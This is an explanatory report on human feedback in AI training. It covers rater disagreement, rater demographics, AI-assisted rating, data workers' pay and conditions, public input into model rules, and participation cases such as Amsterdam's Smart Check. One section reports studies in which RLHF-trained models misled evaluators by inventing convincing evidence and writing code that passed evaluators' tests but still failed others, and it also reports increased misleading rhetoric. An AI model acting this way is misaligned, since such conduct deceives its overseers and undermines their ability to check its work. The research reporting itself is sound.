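Developers may not notice poor ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on data with a known share of the choices reversed. Reversing 10% lowered the usual accuracy score by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the models' scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of choices were reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Reversing 30% did far more harm when the errors fell on close calls, where raters are also least sure.

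### How far raters agree

Raters often disagree with each other and with researchers. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers from a widely used dataset, and they agreed with its existing labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The dataset's own researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

Wu also secretly swapped some of the answers, so that people had to explain why they had preferred the one they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps, but they could no longer see both answers side by side and had to rely on memory. The result shows that people are not strongly attached to their choices, but not that they chose at random, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

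Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves. In one dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful requests were, a rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

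The more consistent raters also rated harm about 13 points higher. Some of this gap could be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters produces a better model. They also accept that many ratings are sound, particularly where one answer is clearly better.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of random disagreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 AI responses, with about five people per response. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the AI model o3's agreement with the human average was 0.58. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that most raters share, and it can hide a real difference between groups.

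### Who does the rating

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such differences. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. The researchers asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

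The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. A group of 100 white Americans could choose a model that suited the population on average but left non-white Americans worse off than if a representative group had chosen. Americans picked even their most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared among four.

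A wider choice of raters does not help much if all the answers are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For example, some people who write to a chatbot about a loss want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model offers four secular replies, ratings can't reveal this difference. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. Asking the models for four answers with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%. After training on sets produced this way, models gave the intended kind of answer more often than the originals did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, against roughly half before. An AI judge both labelled the answers and scored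 the results, so they show that models can learn the preference through training, but not that users were happier.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose how to act in everyday situations, and the average results were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. The mix of raters probably matters most for contested subjects like those in PRISM.

### Raters who use AI

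A rater may also pass the work to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers who pay people online for written answers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 with experience of this, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Earlier work they cite estimated that 30% to 40% of workers used AI for writing. These figures are for written answers, and AI use would be even harder to detect when raters only choose between two options.

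The usual signs, such as a generic style or a very fast answer, are unreliable. Seven of the 44 researchers had still withheld payment from workers they suspected, so some honest workers may have gone unpaid.

Giving raters AI suggestions openly creates a related problem. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community discussions. Those who saw suggestions from a language model were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall pattern of labels. When the researchers used these labels, which reflected automation bias, as the standard for grading the language model, its score went up.

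### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. All could earn more by judging correctly.

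The table shows how often these evaluators approved outputs that were wrong:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to about 35%. Evaluators approved the models' work more often, though the models had hardly become more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and they passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote but still failed others. The evaluators had not become lazy, since the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

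Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two serious faults. The reward model for the questions never received the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was true. In more than 85% of cases, the language model received too little of the passage to work out the answer. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored both faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

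Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. The original measurements still show that evaluators were worse at judging those particular models, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. If a reward cannot depend on the truth, a model can learn little from it except how to sound right. The same would apply if the reward came from a human rater who scored summaries without seeing the document.

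*Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests that the danger is not confined to this experiment. There, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and in one set of tests it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language.

### AI help for raters

One remedy is to give raters an AI critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in AI-written programs, then rated critiques by whether they caught those bugs. Yin and colleagues proposed using planted errors for a different purpose, to set reviewers' pay.

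The critic found substantially more of these bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to a person's 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

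But the critic also invented bugs, and longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They helped mainly by removing bad criticisms, which avoids wrongful overrides. Code suits this approach because a contractor can run it to check a criticism. Help with factual claims may be harder to provide. *Confirmation bias* tested open conversation with an AI and structured research guidance, and concludes that it is not easy to give useful help to people who already know the AI is usually right.

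### How far AI has replaced human ratings

Developers can also have a model do the rating, or reward answers that a computer has verified, such as a program that passes its tests. People outside the companies cannot tell how much of the feedback in 2026 still comes from humans, because developers seldom disclose this. Ghafouri and colleagues write that AI judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

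AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu tested 15 models as judges and found that most detected when someone misreported their choice, but under explicit social pressure the typical model gave up its choice about 91% of the time. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI ratings. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found it months after release, and only by inspecting the data by hand.

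A sensible compromise is to have AI rate every answer and people rate a sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a statistical method for this. In a simplified example, an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People then rate a random sample of 500 and pass 74%, where the AI had passed 80% of the same 500. The AI's pass rate on the sample is six points too high, so the best estimate for the whole set is 80% minus six points, or 74%. Kim proposes assigning more of the human ratings to the kinds of answer where the AI's verdict is the least reliable guide to a person's.

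### Pay, pace and the freedom to object

Most raters and labellers work for contractors rather than for the companies that build the models. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the Dutch research group SOMO counted almost 500 companies in this business and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them. The work includes labelling images and video and rating chatbots.

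In the best-known case, *TIME* reported in 2023 on workers in Kenya at Sama, a contractor that labelled text for OpenAI so that its models would produce less hateful and violent material. According to Tabletowo's *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI*, a Polish account of the investigation, the workers earned at most $2 an hour for reading descriptions of torture, suicide and sexual abuse. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was half that. OpenAI said it had not known about the conditions and that they were Sama's responsibility.

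Sama later worked for Meta, and in April 2026 it announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended the contract. One worker told Arends that this came after a Swedish newspaper reported on intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses, and that there had been threats against whoever leaked the information. She also said that Meta's software recorded toilet breaks. These are one side's claims, but they suggest why a worker who sees something wrong might keep quiet.

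In 2023, *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. Scale AI said such problems were extremely rare. The interviews cannot show how common the problems were, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

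The Indian evidence mostly concerns content moderators. When the contractor Cognizant stopped moderating for Meta in 2020, most of its moderators in Hyderabad moved to another contractor. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) argues that such transfers usually preserve the low pay and close surveillance. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and a lack of mental health protection, though workers valued the flexible hours. The union has an interest in the findings because it represents workers in this industry.

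Conditions vary widely. Raters for Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which Meta funded, earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Data work in Brazil pays less than $2 an hour on average, according to Dias (2026) in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Dias also found that workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements and do not know who the client is. It is hard for workers to object to how their labels are used if they don't know what the labels are for.

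### Do bad conditions make worse data?

The reports of low pay and distress are good reasons to improve working conditions, even if the labels are unaffected. The investigations did not check the labels, so the reports are not evidence that the labels are poor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions. This is likely, since tiredness affects reviewers' judgment in other fields, but the paper offers a framework for detecting the effect and does not measure its size.

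Raters also make many errors under good conditions. OpenAI's contractors missed bugs even when they had 50 minutes for each review, partly because they lacked specialist knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictions among raters who had passed attention checks. A developer could measure the effect of conditions by randomly assigning raters to different time limits or shift lengths and including some answers with known faults. Until someone does this at scale, it's hard to say how much a model would improve if raters had better pay or more time.

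### Can raters stand in for affected people?

Raters can sometimes stand in for the users of an ordinary chatbot, because the person who rates an answer may be much like the person who will read it. PRISM's participants also chose their own topics. A representative group of raters can show that a model's tone offends people of a certain religion, or that its Hindi sounds unnatural.

Raters are poor substitutes for the people affected when the harm comes from what an organisation does with the output. A rater comparing two summaries of a housing claim may prefer the more fluent one without knowing that it reports a monthly wage as a weekly one. If the city believes the error, the claimant, not the rater, loses the rent money. Former claimants would bring more relevant experience to the work, but they would still need to see the payslip to catch the error. They would also need a way to reject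 both summaries, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

Raters also have no binding say. The developer writes the instructions, chooses the answers on offer and decides which ratings to keep, so raters rank no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Kirk and colleagues call even PRISM's form of participation "thin", because the people whose feedback makes RLHF possible do not usually share in the profits.

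## How often affected people are involved, and public input into general-purpose models

Raters answer questions that a developer has already chosen. Official guidance on AI usually asks developers to go further and involve the people a system will affect, ideally early enough for them to influence what the system is for, but few developers seem to do this.

### What guidance promises and what companies do

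Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the guidance with commercial practice. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

The documents list five expected benefits of involvement. Of the 29 organisations, 26 expected it to give affected communities some power over which systems developers build and how. The same number expected developers to learn more about the setting in which people would use a system, and 22 expected them to foresee more of its risks. Sixteen hoped for greater public understanding and trust. Fifteen wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise a system, for example by reporting harm after its launch.

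The practitioners each answered about one system they had worked on. Their motives for involving people were mostly commercial. The most common were to understand people's needs (58%), make the system easier to use (48%) and better meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. Just 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason.

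| Group | Expected the system to affect the group | Involved the group | Involved it, among those who expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 75% | 58% | 62% |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 14% |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 8% |

The last column is the fairest measure, because most practitioners who involved non-users did not expect the system to affect non-users. Of the 42 practitioners who did expect it to affect non-users, six involved them. Of the 37 who expected it to affect the general public, three involved the public. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, but with numbers this small the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

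Involvement also came late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing ease of use (41%), which usually happen after the developer has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with users or affected people. In the city's case, claimants might get to say that an appeal form is confusing, but not that the city should stop scoring applicants. One interviewee who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group said that management responded only to the prospect of bad publicity.

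These percentages are a rough guide to the industry. Kallina and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach. They found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through their own online networks. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in it, and the true rates may be lower still. But a junior programmer may not know whom colleagues consulted, which would make the survey's rates too low.

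### Research projects that call themselves participatory

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers describing AI projects that set out to be participatory, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. It placed each project on a scale from consulting people about their preferences to letting them own the project, and most were close to the consulting end.

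All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose, and only eight let them comment on aspects of the model itself, such as the information it uses or the score at which it flags a case. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's views through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once.

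No project allowed participants to rule out AI. This is partly because of how the researchers selected papers, since a project whose participants decided against AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. But the interviewees also said that people could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would. They blamed management targets, pressure to publish, and a lack of time and money. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of involvement. Another had asked selected participants to train models that would then decide on their behalf, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day on where to send resources.

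The word "participatory" can describe either a single consultation or a project that participants run themselves, so an affected person who hears it used about a system learns little about how much influence anyone had. Delgado and colleagues do not argue that every project should hand over control, and a single consultation may be enough to improve a screen.

### Legal duties to consult

The practitioners' ranking of legal requirements suggests that a legal duty could change what companies do, but the main European and North American rules contain only weak duties to consult.

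Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the harms it could cause them, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints, but they do not have to consult those groups. In 2023 the European Parliament had proposed that most deployers involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies. The final Act mentions such involvement only in its preamble, as an option. The Digital Omnibus postponed the assessment duty, along with others, to 2 December 2027.

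The GDPR already contains a slightly stronger duty. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must carry out an impact assessment and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The organisation initially decides whether seeking those views is appropriate.

In the United States, a March 2024 White House memorandum told federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it refers instead to feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put it into practice.

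Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire and publish the results before using a system to make or support decisions about people. In one part, the department reports which outside groups it consulted. Consulting them counts towards a lower risk score, but the department may answer that it consulted nobody. A bill to regulate AI in private companies lapsed in January 2025.

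None of these rules gives affected people a binding say. Kallina and colleagues suggest that the law require an impact assessment at the very start of development, in which the organisation reports how it agreed the system's purpose with the people affected. This would address the late involvement they found, though an organisation could still report a token meeting.

### Collective Constitutional AI

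The city could find most of the people its benefits tool affects and ask them about it. A general-purpose model, which people may use for anything from homework to medical questions, affects almost everyone, so developers have asked samples of the public how such models should behave.

Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit in San Francisco. It used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles (the constitution) and an AI model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they replaced Anthropic's principles with ones from the public:

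1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers had supplied. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes in all and submitted 1,127 statements.
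3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers ranked the statements by agreement across both groups and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
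5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

The measure of agreement in the fourth step, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' levels of support:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group supported a statement, about 82% of this experiment's participants would agree with it, but it would score only 0.5 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but calls it a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives some protection to a minority that votes as a bloc, but little to one spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejects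 a statement that everyone else supports, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement passes.

Participants mostly agreed with one another, and about half of the ideas in their constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

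The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test of stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. Their ratings of harmlessness differed by a barely significant amount, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

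Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, the comparison is good evidence that public principles can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution, and participants never said what the model should do when two principles conflict. The sample was also entirely American, and the researchers could not balance it by race.

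The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to take from it. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a rulebook for its models. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input into these rules and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with around a third living in the United States.

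Participants each saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. On average, participants agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

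The 80% figure does not mean people approved 80% of the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. The ranking model had also been trained on human preferences, so where a rule was vague, it may have favoured the answer people tend to like.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether the wording brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. Nobody showed the final proposals to the participants.

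OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. One adopted change made clear that a model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also favoured allowing political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and safeguards.

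In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotica feature. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was retreating from the idea after technical problems in testing and was prioritizing business tools. It is not clear that the survey influenced either decision.

OpenAI has continued this work with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Survey participants wrote or rated the criteria, which often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge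 that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They also tested whether the criteria predict what people like. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers and preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores predicted the group's overall ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right. Participants had not seen the criteria that others wrote, so they could not support one another's ideas, as participants in Anthropic's experiment could. OpenAI offers the criteria as a way to study disagreement and diagnose a model's behaviour, and says they do not represent its own views.

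### The problem of scale

A larger sample would solve only part of the problem. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show what the group thinks. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from paid raters but covered only five countries.

Combining everyone's views into one set of rules also hides disagreement. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model trained to satisfy average preferences may suit "no one in particular". They cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile was a mixture that matched no real population. A developer can let users adjust a model to their own values, but this doesn't help affected people who never use the model.

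People also find it hard to comment on a system without knowing what it will be used for. A benefit claimant asked about a tool that summarises housing claims might immediately warn that some employers pay weekly and others monthly, but would have no reason to mention payslips in a survey about how chatbots should behave.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argued in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose, because participatory methods depend on a particular setting and developers design general models to work in any setting. They proposed dividing the work into three layers. The bottom layer is the general model. The top layer is a single application, where the people it affects can discuss a definite task. The middle layer, which they call the "subfloor", is where people concerned with one field,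 such as medicine, finance or journalism, develop shared data, tests and rules.

Claimants' groups, caseworkers and welfare lawyers from many cities could build a shared set of test cases for housing benefits, including payslips with unusual pay periods. Any city could run these tests before buying a tool, and its own claimants would only have to deal with local questions. The same volunteers would not have to repeat the work in every city, and a small group could contribute where its knowledge matters most.

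Someone has to pay for the middle layer and decide who belongs to it, and the developer of the general model can change that model without asking anyone. Some choices are made only at the level of the general model, such as which languages the training data covers and which requests the model refuses by default. The public can influence those choices only through the developer or through law.

### Influence without power

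Developers argue that somebody has to choose a model's default behaviour and that a broad sample of the public is a better guide than a few employees. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people with different values may still accept rules that come from a fair procedure. Written principles also let outsiders see and dispute the values a developer has chosen, which is difficult when those values are implicit in thousands of raters' choices.

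Critics of participatory design use the term "pseudo-participation" for exercises in which people only choose among options that others have prepared. This criticism, described by Delgado and colleagues, fits OpenAI's survey fairly well, since the company wrote the prompts and supplied the answers, although participants could add their own criteria. It fits Anthropic's experiment less well, because participants proposed most of the statements, but they did not choose the cut-off or decide whether a product would use the result. Both exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The danger is that a developer gains public approval for rules that it remains free to change. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns, because people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated steps.

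Giving participants the final decision would not solve the problem. They judged political messages one at a time and had no reason to consider what millions of tailored messages could do to an election. The participants, about 1,000 English readers, also had no mandate from the people those messages would target. OpenAI was probably wise to refuse on this point. But the same power lets a company reject a request because it is expensive or bad for business, and participants cannot challenge the reason the company gives.

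A developer could give people more influence without holding a binding vote on every rule. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, examined documents from four urban planning projects and concluded that outsiders can rarely trace a contribution to a change in the system, and that participants seldom have enforceable rights or lasting pay. Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger" that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that those responsible can repeat on later versions. If claimants had reported the payslip error, the city would have to check for it again after every update. Authorised community representatives could also pause particular functions, and contributors could be paid for as long as their tests remained useful. Mushkani checked that the ledger's data format works but has not tried the ledger in a running system.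 Representatives could pause a function only where an organisation had agreed to give them that power.

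## Affected groups with a say over deployed systems: case studies

How much affected people can change a system depends heavily on their power, which differed widely in the following cases from Amsterdam, the United States and Germany. Most of these cases are well documented because people fought over them, so they are poor evidence of how often involvement succeeds.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

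When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a tool called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. The tool was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

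Claimants had a formal voice through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 claimants and representatives of claimants' organisations. Under a city ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the council could give advice whether or not officials asked for it. The city's executive had to explicitly consider that advice, but the council could not block a decision. The city had to keep the council informed and gave it a secretary, and members received an expense allowance.

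Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, thought the use of personal data was disproportionate to the small number of irregular applications, and objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project, and the council ended its involvement.

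Two months later, the city's first test showed that the tool was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for this version:

| Share wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
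| Of those the tool flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the third shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. If the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the measure in the first row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Who should bear a tool's mistakes cannot be decided by statistics, and claimants can judge the harm those mistakes do at least as well as data scientists can.

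The developers then changed how much weight the training gave to applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and the gap nearly disappeared in tests. In spring and summer 2023, the city ran a pilot on almost 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public description in the Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to prevent automation bias. None of the three employees had the job of looking for bias across all the flags.

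Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the tool was barely better than the old process at identifying applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the tool appeared to work better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may use different measures, since the share of flags that are wrong can fall while the number of people wrongly flagged rises.

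"Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the difference between men and women. Suppose men and women applied in equal numbers and the tool wrongly flagged 100 people. A 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men, which could easily happen by chance. The pilot would have needed to be about four times as large to make chance an unlikely explanation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the tool did not discriminate. Project staff had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the tool. The elected city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

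The claimants clearly influenced the design, because the developers dropped variables the claimants had objected to. Their influence on the decision to stop is much less certain. The city began a live pilot a year after they advised against it. When Groot Wassink, the alderman, stopped the project 20 months after their letter, he cited the pilot's failure to rule out discrimination, which was only one of their three objections. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended ending the project that month, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the decision partly to mounting political pressure. The claimants' opposition was probably part of that pressure, but there is no sign that it would have stopped the tool if it had passed its tests.

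The process was still unfair after the city stopped the tool and went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that members had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand for paperwork.

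In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not show a connection. Claimants then had no council for a year. The new council, established by Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), can also only advise. The city's executive chose its first members, and the rules exclude everyone who had served on the old council, with the stated aim of giving others a turn. The new council gets more help than the old one, including officials who explain policy questions and draft its advice as it wishes. Dutch law requires cities to involve claimants but lets the cities decide much of how they do so, which allowed Amsterdam to dissolve a council that had criticised it.

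### Three American cases

Pandey and Saxena compare participation in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Allegheny's screening tool scores families named in reports of child abuse or neglect, and they cannot opt out. The county says community engagement was a priority, and it held six meetings about the tool, including three early ones with outside stakeholders. Its own evaluation lists the people consulted as county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that names affected families as participants, though a parent may have attended without the county recording it.

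Some people at these meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. Critics' more basic objection is that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. An ethics review for the county supported the tool largely because it was the most accurate predictor available, but that does not answer the objection. Call workers could override the scores, but families had no power over the tool, and nothing in the record shows that they changed it.

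Researchers later asked families about such algorithms. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues, including one of the tool's developers, reported on workshops with 83 people, among them parents, child welfare staff and service providers. Much of the participants' unease came from distrust of the child welfare system itself. In 2022 Logan Stapleton and colleagues described workshops with 35 people who had been through the system or worked in it. Participants proposed using data to support families, as well as alternatives that used little or no technology. These research projects gave nobody a say in Allegheny's decisions, but they suggest that families would have raised questions the county's meetings did not cover.

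Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at businesses. Pandey and Saxena write that the contract had no public input or city council approval, so residents could object only once the system was in place. Residents objected openly and at length, and a coalition of civil rights groups wanted the city to stop using facial recognition. In September 2019 the civilian Board of Police Commissioners restricted its use to still images and serious crimes, but did not ban it.

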